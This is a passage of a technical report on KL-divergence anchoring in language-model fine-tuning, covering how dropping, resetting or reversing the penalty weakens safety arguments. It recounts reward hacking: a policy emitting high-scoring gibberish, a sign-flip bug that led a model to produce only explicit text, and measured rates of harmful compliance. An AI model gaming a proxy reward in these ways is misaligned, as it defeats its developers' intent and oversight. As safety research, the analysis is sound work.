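# Which safety arguments fail when fine-tuning rewards distance from the base model

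## The KL anchor: how fine-tuning is held near a base model

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when a developer trains it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called fine-tuning.

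Much fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, which treats the model as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for any given prompt. The policy generates responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network that developers have fitted to people's judgements of which responses are better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from checking whether the final answer matches the known one or the program passes its tests. Both kinds of score are proxy rewards, which means they approximate what the developers want, and a policy can often raise them in ways the developers did not want.

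Partly for that reason, developers have long added a second term to the training objective that penalises distance from a fixed starting model. They usually measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Much reasoning about safety depends on the penalty acting as an anchor. If a tuned model must stay close to a model whose behaviour people have already studied, much of what they know about the old model should carry over to the new one. But many recent training recipes drop the penalty, and some methods for exploration, unlearning and debiasing instead reward distance on at least part of the data.

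### Divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outputs, the KL divergence of P from Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

where the sum runs over every output y. Each output contributes the logarithm of how much likelier P makes it than Q does, weighted by how often P produces it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. It is not a distance in the ordinary sense, because KL(P ‖ Q) and KL(Q ‖ P) generally differ.

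Suppose a user asks for a book recommendation and the model can only name a novel, ask what the user likes, or insult the user. The reference model, from which training measures distance, gives these three outputs probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Here are two policies that fine-tuning might produce from it.

| | Names a novel | Asks a question | Insults | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
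|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowed policy | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| Shifted policy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 |

KL(policy ‖ reference) is only 0.62 nats for the narrowed policy, which has almost stopped asking questions, and 1.61 nats for the shifted policy, which insults half its users. KL(reference ‖ policy) reverses the ranking and is larger for the narrowed policy. The first divergence averages over the policy's outputs, so it is large when the policy often produces outputs that the reference hardly ever produces. The second averages over the reference's outputs, so it is large when the policy has nearly stopped producing outputs that are common under the reference.

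Lambert explains in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that fine-tuning penalties usually put the policy first in the KL divergence. The literature calls this order the "reverse KL", a name unrelated to rewarding distance. The order suits safety in one respect, because it penalises new and strange behaviour most, but it penalises lost variety only lightly. If a policy confines itself to a set of outputs with total probability p under the reference, and keeps the reference's proportions within that set, the divergence is exactly ln(1/p). That is 0.69 nats when p is one half and 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand.

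### The anchored objective

Anchored training looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − β · KL(trained policy ‖ reference)

averaged over the training prompts. The coefficient β is an exchange rate between reward and nats. Say a faulty proxy reward gives the insult one point and the other two outputs nothing. The shifted policy then earns 0.49 more than the reference and pays 1.61 times β. At β = 1 the move loses by a wide margin; at β = 0.1 it gains 0.33, and training will make it. So the anchor never forbids an output that the reference can produce. It sets a price, and a large enough reward covers the price.

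The rest of this report distinguishes four training regimes by the sign of β. Anchored training has a positive β, which penalises distance from the reference. Unanchored training has a β of zero, so only the reward counts. Reversed training has a negative β, which rewards the policy for differing from the reference. Split training rewards distance on some data and penalises it on the rest, as when a developer wants a model to lose its knowledge of one subject and keep everything else.

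### Per token and per response

A policy's KL divergence from the reference model can be measured at each token or over the whole response. The whole-response divergence is the expected sum of the per-token divergences along responses that the policy itself writes, so small per-token divergences add up. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses this identity to find errors in common training code. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues let policies that wrote 24 tokens move 6 nats per response on one task and 10 on another, or 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens and moves only 0.01 nats at each moves 200 nats in total. Ten nats are enough to confine a policy to a set of responses that the reference produces about once in 22,000 tries, and 200 nats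 allow responses that it would never produce in practice.

For long responses, a small per-token average can also be misleading, because the change may be concentrated in a few tokens. A 500-token response at 0.01 nats per token has a total KL of 5 nats, all of which may come from the first word, where a refusal and a compliant answer begin to differ. A reported KL figure means little unless the reader knows whether it is a per-token average or a total.

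### The model at the other end of the penalty

Lambert notes that the reference model is most often the instruction-tuned model, the product of an earlier round of fine-tuning on example conversations, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Even Ziegler and colleagues, in their style experiments, used a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on a corpus of novels and then sharpened by lowering the sampling temperature. Writers still often call the reference "the base model". *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) does so throughout, though one of the models tuned in the paper is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. A result about distance from an instruction-tuned reference does not directly apply to distance from the pretrained model.

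Safety arguments also need a trusted policy, a source of behaviour that people have reason to trust, such as careful human writers. A base model or an instruction-tuned model only approximates it. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL penalty as a guard against drift from "a trusted SFT policy", where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. The paper assumes that this policy deserves trust, and evidence for that has to come from outside the training objective.

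A fine-tuned policy can be far from a trusted policy even when the reference is close to both, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. In the book recommendation example, the reference insults the user once in 100 times. If careful writers do so once in 10,000 times and otherwise split their answers much as the reference does, the reference is only 0.04 nats from them. The shifted policy is 1.61 nats from the reference but 3.91 nats from the careful writers, far more than the sum of the other two distances. Anchoring to an imitation of trustworthy people therefore carries over the imitation's mistakes, and training penalizes those mistakes according to their probability under the reference rather than under the trusted policy.

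### Why developers added the penalty

KL control of sequence models began with music generation. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on melodies, froze one copy, and tuned another using a reward based on rules of music theory and a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. They also applied the method to generating drug-like molecules. They worried that hand-written rewards are incomplete and that reinforcement learning on them overwrites what the network learned from data. They did not fully trust the data either, because it has its own biases, so they presented the method as a way to avoid relying on either source alone.

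Ziegler and colleagues gave three purposes for the penalty in language models. It keeps outputs varied, and it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because they asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and relevant. To keep the divergence near a chosen target, they used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when it was below, by at most 2% per update.

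Ziegler and colleagues showed what happens without the penalty in a simple case, where the goal was positive sentiment and the reward came from a classifier of product reviews. The policy answered every sampled prompt with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated such outputs 99.97% positive. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for entropy, that is, for variety, the policy produced more varied gibberish with the same score. Variety alone was not enough, because the policy needed a pull towards language in particular, which the reference model supplied.

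An accident in the same project shows that the KL penalty kept the model's text fluent but did little else. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was still pulled towards natural language while it optimised for negative sentiment. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had ended.

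### Dropping the penalty, resetting it, moving it

RLHF has largely kept the KL penalty, which Lambert describes as standard in most implementations as of 2026. RLVR has moved away from it. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models. It builds on GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against other responses to the same prompt, but removes GRPO's KL term. The team briefly argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model that learns to write long chains of thought (the reasoning text before an answer) moves far from its starting point anyway.

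This argument is weak as stated. Reasoning models move far from the base model, so a penalty would hold them back, but holding them back might still be useful. The published results don't settle the question either. The score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rises from 30 with plain GRPO to 50 with the full recipe as the team adds five changes one after another, but removing the KL term is not one of the five. Lambert gives a better reason in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, which is that a check of the final answer is much harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. Others have dropped the penalty in any case. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, follows DAPO directly in doing so. Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained without the penalty. He also reports a measurement from TMax, a recipe for agents that work in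 a computer terminal, in which a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero.

Lambert also points to evidence that reinforcement learning on a policy's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model even with no penalty. This tendency has been observed, but nothing in the objective enforces it.

A reference reset is a compromise between keeping the penalty and dropping it. The developer keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the policy can diverge far from its first reference over thousands of steps, and that periodic updates balance exploration against stability. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a study of prolonged training, the KL term gradually came to dominate the loss and the policy almost stopped changing until a reset let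 it move again.

Each reset also removes the penalty on the distance already covered. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every stage of training between resets converges, the optimum at the end of stage i is the same as for a single run anchored to the original model with β divided by i. After ten stages the original anchor has a tenth of its stated strength, and that strength approaches zero as the number of stages grows.

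Under the faulty reward for insults, for example, the best anchored policy at β = 1 multiplies the odds of an insult by e, about 2.7, because the optimum reweights each reference probability by the exponential of reward over β. One leg therefore takes insults from 1% of responses to 2.7%. Five legs take them to 60% and ten to 99.6%. No single leg covers more than 0.13 nats, so a log of the divergence from the current reference would show only small values, even though the policy ends ten legs 4.6 nats from where it began. Resets do appear to help. In the RLHF experiments of *Gradient Regularization*, they outperformed both a lower fixed β and a schedule that shrank β to match, plausibly because each leg stays near a region where the reward model has worked well. But they limit the pace of drift without limiting the total.

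The newest penalties measure distance from the copy of the model that generated the training data, not from a starting model. To save time, training systems generate a large batch of responses with one copy and then make several updates, so the model in training moves away from that copy. Lambert argues that for agents that take dozens of turns, this gap, rather than drift from the initial model, has become the failure that matters. GLM-5, Kimi and a method called DPPO discard the learning signal from tokens on which the two copies disagree too much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does the same for whole responses that scored badly and on which the copies disagree too much. Successful training can depend on this kind of limit. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) includes experiments that train small models from scratch, with no reference model, and use a KL penalty towards the copy that generated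 the data. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rose as training went on.

A limit on drift from the sampling copy doesn't support a safety argument that the model stays near its base, though, because the limit resets at every batch. DAPO describes the older clipping rule, which most of these algorithms share. With the usual setting, one update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to at most about 0.012. Twenty-five consecutive increases of 20% would bring it to about 0.95.

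### When the actual pull differs from the stated one

Even when a recipe includes the KL penalty, the code may apply a different one. Software can't sum over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from samples. The standard estimate for a sampled response is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. This estimate is correct on average, but differentiating it to update the model gives the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each response and how often each response is sampled, and automatic differentiation accounts only for the first. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient averages exactly to zero. The penalty therefore adds noise to the updates without pulling the model toward the reference, even though the objective contains a KL term and the dashboard shows a KL value.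 In their small test problem, the divergence increased.

GRPO uses a different estimator, K3, which adds a correction term to reduce noise. Differentiating it does produce a pull, but for a single choice it is the pull of the other direction, KL(reference ‖ policy), and Tang and Munos call this effect incidental. Liu and colleagues calculate its strength. A correct implementation pushes a response down in proportion to the log-ratio, which for the shifted policy's insults is ln 50, or 3.9. GRPO's version gives 0.98 and can never exceed 1, however much more likely a response is under the policy than under the reference. For responses the policy has largely abandoned, GRPO's pull is too strong. The narrowed policy's neglected question gets an upward pull of 48 where the correct figure is 3.9, but the policy seldom samples it, so the corrections are large but infrequent. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reweights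 the samples to remove this bias.

Code that applies a correct penalty to each token separately enforces at best part of the whole-response penalty, because it doesn't account for how an early token steers the response towards later tokens where the divergence is large.

Shah and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with the log-ratio and K3 each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. The log-ratio in the reward, which gives the correct pull, trained stably. Placing it in the loss made some runs unstable, and K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried. GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which was stable but weaker. With β at 0.05, the correct version beat GRPO's on Qwen by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. On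 Llama, the larger gain was on mathematics, at 16%. These tests measure accuracy on two models of modest size, not harmful outputs, but they establish that a published β without the code is not enough to tell how strongly training held the model or in which direction. GRPO's error affects the pull on newly favoured outputs, which most safety arguments need.

### Five arguments that lean on the anchor

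The argument from rare harms is that if the reference model almost never produces some harmful output, a policy within a small divergence of it must also produce that output rarely. The argument from reward errors is that a proxy is most accurate on outputs like those its makers judged, so an anchor that keeps the policy among such outputs should limit the damage from the proxy's mistakes elsewhere. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior that the reward only updates, and the argument from character is that the tuned model therefore keeps the broadly human dispositions that pretraining gave it. For oversight, the hope is that people can still read and check a chain of thought held close to ordinary language. The argument from abilities is that fine-tuning near a base model mostly brings out what that model could already do,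 so tests of the base model are a fair guide to what the tuned one can do.

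## What the optimum becomes when distance is rewarded

When the KL term anchors the policy to the reference model, the best-scoring policy is a smooth reweighting of that model. Flipping the term's sign to reward distance instead favours a policy that gives the same output every time. Both results follow from a few lines of algebra if the policy can represent any probability distribution.

In the formulas below, which assume one fixed prompt, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference model and r(y) is the reward for output y. E[r] is the policy's expected reward, and β and λ are positive numbers. The surprisal of an output is −ln π₀(y), the negative logarithm of its probability under the reference. In the book recommendation example, naming a novel has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and an insult has 4.61.

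| Regime | Training maximises | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored | E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) | Proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) |
| Unanchored | E[r] | Any policy that gives only top-scoring outputs |
| Reversed | E[r] + λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) | Always the output with the highest r(y) + λ · surprisal |
| Split | The anchored objective on some data, the reversed one on the rest | The anchored formula on some prompts, a single output on each of the others |

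The last row assumes that the policy can treat each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so changing its answers to one set of prompts also changes its answers to others. This is the main practical difficulty in unlearning. A developer can also split the possible answers to a single prompt, for instance by rewarding distance only in answers that a checker accepts.

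### The anchored optimum

To find the best anchored policy, write out the divergence and collect everything under one logarithm:

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) )

The products π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) do not generally add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective then becomes

β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

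The policy appears only in the divergence term, which is zero only when π equals π*, so the unique best policy is π*. This standard derivation appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers the last line the better description of anchored training, which on this view matches a target distribution and only incidentally maximises a reward. The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, and the argument from character is based on that fact.

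Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = ( π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ) · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If two outputs earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) applies this to verifiable rewards, where all correct answers usually score 1, so lowering β does not make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. For the two to be equally likely, the rarer output's reward must be higher by β times the difference in their surprisal under the reference model. For outputs with reference probabilities of 0.90 and 0.001, that difference is 6.8 nats, so at β = 0.1 the rarer one must earn 0.68 more.

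The exponential factor is always positive, so the anchored optimum gives some probability to every output that the reference can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a policy trained this way cannot collapse onto a few outputs, but this is true only in the sense that none of those probabilities reaches zero. Suppose the reference finds two answers equally likely, and 80% of raters prefer the first. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) calculate in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, with a reward model fitted to those raters and β at 0.1, the optimum gives the first answer 99.9999% of the time. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and smaller values make the optimum favor the first answer even more.

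When β is zero, the reference model drops out of the objective, and every policy that gives only correct answers scores 1, whether it repeats one answer or varies among all of them. Dymetman shows that when β is positive but shrinks towards zero, the optimum instead approaches the reference model with the wrong answers filtered out and the right ones kept in their original proportions. In Dymetman's example, the reference model gives three correct outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36.

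A weak anchor is an unreliable tie-breaker, though, because a real network can only approximate the filtered model. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in the same example. One is correct 93% of the time and spreads its answers almost exactly as the filtered model does. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives one particular answer 88% of the time. Once β falls below about 0.064, the second policy scores higher on the objective.

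### Rewarding the divergence itself

Reversed training maximises E[r] + λ · KL(π ‖ π₀). Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, and KL divergence is convex in them, which means that a mixture of two policies is never further from π₀ than the average of their two distances. Mixing therefore never raises the score. Since every policy is a mixture of policies that each give only one output, at least one of those single-output policies scores as well as anything else. A policy that always gives y has a divergence equal to the surprisal of y, so the winner is the output with the highest value of

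r(y) − λ · ln π₀(y)

Suppose the reward in the book recommendation example is sensible, giving one point for naming a novel or asking a question and nothing for an insult. For λ below 0.257, the best policy asks a question every time, because a question is slightly rarer under the reference than a novel. Above 0.257, the best policy insults every user. With the same reward, an anchor of strength 0.257 would instead cut insults from 1 in 100 responses to about 1 in 4,800.

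Splitting the divergence into two parts helps explain the collapse onto a single output. KL(π ‖ π₀) equals the policy's average surprisal under the reference minus the policy's own entropy. Rewarding the divergence therefore penalises variety and gives the largest reward to the outputs least likely under the reference, which are the ones an anchor penalises most.

If the reference gives some output a probability of zero, its surprisal is infinite and the objective has no maximum. Language models normally give every token some probability, so a response of fixed length has finite surprisal, but surprisal adds up over tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the least likely next token always has a surprisal of at least 11.5 nats, so a string of a thousand such tokens has at least 11,500. Even with λ at 0.001, that string gets a bonus of at least 11.5, while the reward often cannot exceed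 1. The optimal reversed policy would therefore fill the available space with text that is extremely improbable under the reference.

Rewarding the other direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π), fails more easily. It grows without limit as the policy's probability of any one output approaches zero, so the objective has no maximum even for a reference that can produce everything. An ordinary anchor cannot balance it, because the anchor's penalty for abandoning an output is finite. The penalty is only 0.67 nats for a policy that never asks what the user likes and otherwise keeps the reference's proportions. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, nevertheless include a bonus of this form, the policy's average surprisal at responses drawn from the reference, which equals KL(π₀ ‖ π) plus a constant. They apply it only to responses that lost a comparison, and their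 results were stable only when the bonus was between about a millionth and a hundredth of the main loss.

### Keeping the anchor and paying for surprisal

A developer who wants more unusual outputs can keep the anchor at strength β and add a separate bonus for surprisal at strength λ:

E[r] + λ · E[−ln π₀(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The bonus is simply more reward, so the anchored formula still applies with r(y) − λ · ln π₀(y) in place of r(y). The optimum is proportional to

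π₀(y)^(1 − λ/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

A surprisal bonus leaves the entropy part of the anchor at full strength, so the optimum stays spread over many outputs instead of collapsing onto one. The bonus changes the exponent on the reference model. When λ is below β, the exponent is positive and the optimum flattens the reference distribution. When λ equals β, the exponent is zero and the reference has no influence. When λ is above β, the exponent is negative, and among outputs with the same reward the optimum favours those least likely under the reference. A bonus for the divergence would instead weaken the whole anchor from β to β − λ, turning it into a distance reward once λ exceeded β.

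Take a reference that gives three outputs probabilities of 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, with equal rewards.

| Bonus | Common output | Uncommon output | Rare output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| λ = 0.5β | 73.3% | 24.3% | 2.4% |
| λ = β | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| λ = 1.5β | 2.9% | 8.9% | 88.2% |
| λ = 2β | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |

The optimum changes sharply around the threshold. Raising λ from 0.5β to 1.5β increases the rare output's probability from 2.4% to 88.2%.

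When outputs earn different rewards, a worse but rarer output becomes more likely than a better one if λ − β, multiplied by its extra surprisal, exceeds its shortfall in reward. Suppose the rare output is wrong and earns 0 while the others earn 1, with λ at twice β. At β = 1 the optimum still gives the wrong output 97% of the time, but at β = 0.1 it does so only 0.4% of the time, because reward counts for ten times as much. Reward protects less against this when responses are long. Two responses of several thousand tokens can easily differ by 200 nats of surprisal, and then a λ more than 0.005 above β is enough to outweigh a full point of reward.

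A language model also has far more possible outputs than the three in the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^2500 strings of 500 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. At λ = β, the optimum weights all these strings by reward alone. If the checker scores only the final answer, gibberish strings that end in the right answer vastly outnumber readable solutions with the same score, so the optimal model will almost always produce gibberish that ends in the right answer.

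GX-Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by restricting the bonus to good outputs, meaning those above a reward threshold. They pick one good output as a standard, usually the most likely one under the reference model, and give every other good output the standard's reward plus β times the difference in surprisal between the two. This is the λ = β case applied only to good outputs, and it makes all of them equally likely at the optimum. In the example where the rare output is wrong and β = 1, plain anchoring produces the wrong output 0.04% of the time, and an unrestricted bonus at λ = β produces it 15.5% of the time. The restricted bonus makes the two correct outputs equally common and reduces the wrong one to 0.02%.

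The restriction depends on the correctness check, since a wrong output that passes gets the full bonus, and the most improbable of these outputs get the largest bonuses. The method in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally et al., 2026) also limits the size of the bonus. It scores each correct response by the average surprisal of its 100 most surprising tokens under a frozen reference, standardizes that score against other correct responses to the same prompt, and caps the result at two standard deviations either way. With a weight of 0.1, the bonus can add or subtract at most 0.2, however improbable the text. The λ = β threshold doesn't apply to a bonus like this, because the bonus stops growing with surprisal once it reaches the cap.

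### Methods that only resemble a distance reward

An entropy bonus differs from a distance reward, though both make unlikely outputs more common. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out, entropy depends only on the policy's own probabilities, not on the reference model. If a developer adds an entropy bonus of strength η to an anchor of strength β, the exponent on the reference becomes β/(β + η). This shrinks towards zero as η grows but never reaches it, so the bonus can flatten the reference's probabilities but can't reverse their order. In the three-output example, setting η = β gives the rare output a probability of 2.4%, which approaches one third only as η goes to infinity.

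Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with essentially this objective, raising the total weight on entropy to as much as 11 times the weight on staying likely under the reference. At that setting the exponent is 1/11, which flattens the reference about as much as a surprisal bonus with λ = 0.91β. Output became more diverse, but quality began to fall at the high settings. The entropy bonus also weakens the effect of reward, which a surprisal bonus at fixed β does not. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that when the reference is uniform, the anchor differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant.

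Other methods reward novelty relative to the model's own current or earlier behaviour. *CDE* (2025) rewards responses with high perplexity, a measure of average surprisal per token, under the current policy, and caps the bonus relative to the original reward. *ExTra* (2026) stores numerical summaries of earlier responses and rewards correct responses that differ from them. When training begins, the policy is usually still a copy of the reference, so surprisal is the same under both. Later the two can rank responses in opposite orders. For the shifted policy in the book recommendation example, which insults half its users, surprisal under the current policy is 1.39 nats for naming a novel and 0.69 for an insult. Under the reference, it is 0.69 for naming a novel and 4.61 for an insult. A bonus for novelty under the current policy would therefore push this policy back towards ordinary behaviour.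 Maniparambil and colleagues chose a frozen reference to stop the target from moving in this way.

Dropping the penalty doesn't reward distance either. Without it, training favors neither a policy that stays close to the reference nor one that strays, provided that both earn the same reward. Changing the direction of the penalty also changes the anchor. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) replaces the usual penalty with KL(π₀ ‖ π) and adds an entropy bonus. The policy can then produce outputs to which the reference gives zero probability, which the usual penalty rules out, but it earns no reward simply for producing them.

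Some exploration bonuses have no effect at the optimum. Li and colleagues examined a family of bonuses that train the reward model to raise the best score available to an anchored policy, which is meant to make the reward model overrate unfamiliar responses. The reward model can satisfy such a bonus by adding the same amount to every response's score. This doesn't change how responses compare with each other, so the optimal policies are the same with or without the bonus. Li and colleagues add that practical versions of these methods often help because their approximations of the formula restore a push away from the reference.

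### Where training actually goes

Training usually begins with the policy equal to the reference, where the divergence is at its minimum and the KL term has no slope, so a reward for divergence does nothing at the first step. Once the ordinary reward or random noise has moved the policy, the distance reward amplifies the movement, whatever its direction. The narrowed policy from the book recommendation example names a novel 98% of the time. The distance reward adds 0.67 nats for each novel, subtracts 3.9 for each question and is neutral on insults, so further training narrows the policy to novels alone. Always insulting the user would earn 4.61 nats of divergence, against 0.69 for always naming a novel, but training has no path to that policy. Every single-output policy is a local maximum of the reversed objective, because giving a tiny probability to any other output lowers the divergence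 faster than any finite reward can compensate. The formula identifies the best of these local maxima, but a run may end at any of them.

A surprisal bonus changes the policy from the first step, but it doesn't affect all outputs equally. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyse an idealised policy with one adjustable score per output in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, and show that the push on each score is proportional to the output's current probability. In the three-output example with equal rewards, the rare output has by far the largest bonus, but the initial push on the uncommon output is 30 times as strong because the policy produces it 99 times as often. The gap between the two outputs therefore widens at first, even when λ is 2β and the rare output would have 98.9% of the probability at the optimum.

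Sampling makes this worse. If the policy draws 16 responses per prompt, only about 1.6% of those groups will contain an output with a probability of 0.001. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows that in GRPO, the probability of an unsampled response can change only through the parameters it shares with the sampled ones. Runs also end early, and Maniparambil and colleagues took their best mathematics model from step 15 of training with the bonus. A few steps of a capped bonus may move a model in a useful direction without bringing it close to the distribution that the formula describes, or to the harmful optima.

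Coding errors that distort a penalty on distance from the base model also distort a reward for distance. A penalty that produces only noise still produces only noise when its sign is flipped. With GRPO's estimator, a flipped penalty would reinforce new behaviour too weakly and suppress abandoned behaviour much too strongly, so the run would mostly lose old behaviour and gain little new behaviour.

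Anchored training limits how far a policy can diverge if it scores at least as well as the reference model on the full objective, even when the run stops before the optimum. The penalty is zero for the reference model, so such a policy must have gained at least β times its divergence in reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1, its average divergence cannot exceed 1/β, which is 20 nats at β = 0.05. Unanchored training has no such limit, and under a distance reward a larger divergence improves the score.

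## The argument that rare harms stay rare

The most direct safety argument for a KL anchor concerns things a model should almost never do, such as explaining how to build a bomb or deleting a user's database. It runs as follows:

1. The trusted policy almost never does the harmful thing.
2. The reference model imitates the trusted policy well, so it almost never does it either.
3. The tuned policy has a small KL divergence from the reference.
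4. A policy with a small divergence from a model that almost never does something also almost never does it.

This argument depends on the fine-tuned model diverging little from the base model, and dropping the anchor to the base model removes that condition. It is weaker than it looks even with the anchor, because a rare event can become common despite a small divergence, and a model that imitates careful people well can still give some probability to things they would never do.

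### How rare the harm is under the reference

A claim that a model "almost never" does harm needs a number, because deployed models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million queries a day and does harm once in a million answers will do harm about once a day.

Angell and colleagues also measured how often ordinary safety-tuned models misbehave. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and drew 10,000 responses to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 samples it did so at least once for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the rate rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Developers often use instruction-tuned models like these as the reference, and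 for many requests their rate of harm is evidently nearer one in 10,000 than one in a million. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so the premise that the reference almost never does harm can hold for one prompt and fail for another with the same meaning.

### Quantilization, which caps every output

The argument does work for the quantilizer, a kind of limited optimiser that Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in a 2016 workshop paper. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under the trusted distribution.

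A quantilizer makes each action in the top fraction 1/q times as likely as before and all other actions impossible, so no action's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this as a lemma. The average of any nonnegative measure of harm can therefore rise by at most the same factor, and nobody needs to know in advance what the harm is. If an action drawn from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing some harm, an action chosen by a 1% quantilizer has at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing it.

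Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best strategy with this guarantee. A strategy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution would break the guarantee if only that action were costly. The quantilizer scores highest within this cap because it raises the probability of each action to the cap, starting with the best, until no probability is left. Drawing n responses from a reference model and keeping the best one has a similar cap: each response becomes at most n times as likely, because it can be chosen only if it is among the n draws.

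The guarantee caps expected cost at a multiple of the expected cost under the trusted distribution, so that baseline cost has to be small to begin with. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, note that people keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%, but that it is hard to put a similar limit on how bad a one-in-a-billion event could be. The multiple also compounds over repeated decisions, so an agent that applies a 10% quantilizer to each of ten decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely.

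Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the direction of the score's errors. If the score can overrate an action but never underrate it, and the demonstrations lose at most k on average through what the score leaves out, a quantilizer loses at most k/q. If the score can also underrate actions without limit, the guarantee disappears, because large hidden benefits in the demonstrations can offset large hidden harms in the average, and the quantilizer may select the harms. Carey tested quantilizers on three altered video-game and control tasks. They beat a pure optimiser on all three but clearly beat plain imitation on only one, a hopping robot, which was not the task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

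### What a KL budget allows

A limit on KL divergence caps an average over outputs and leaves each single output free. To see what this does to rare events, sort all outputs into harmful and harmless. Let p be the probability of harm under the reference, a its probability under the tuned policy, and D the KL budget in nats. Merging outputs into groups can only lower a divergence, so

a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)) ≤ D

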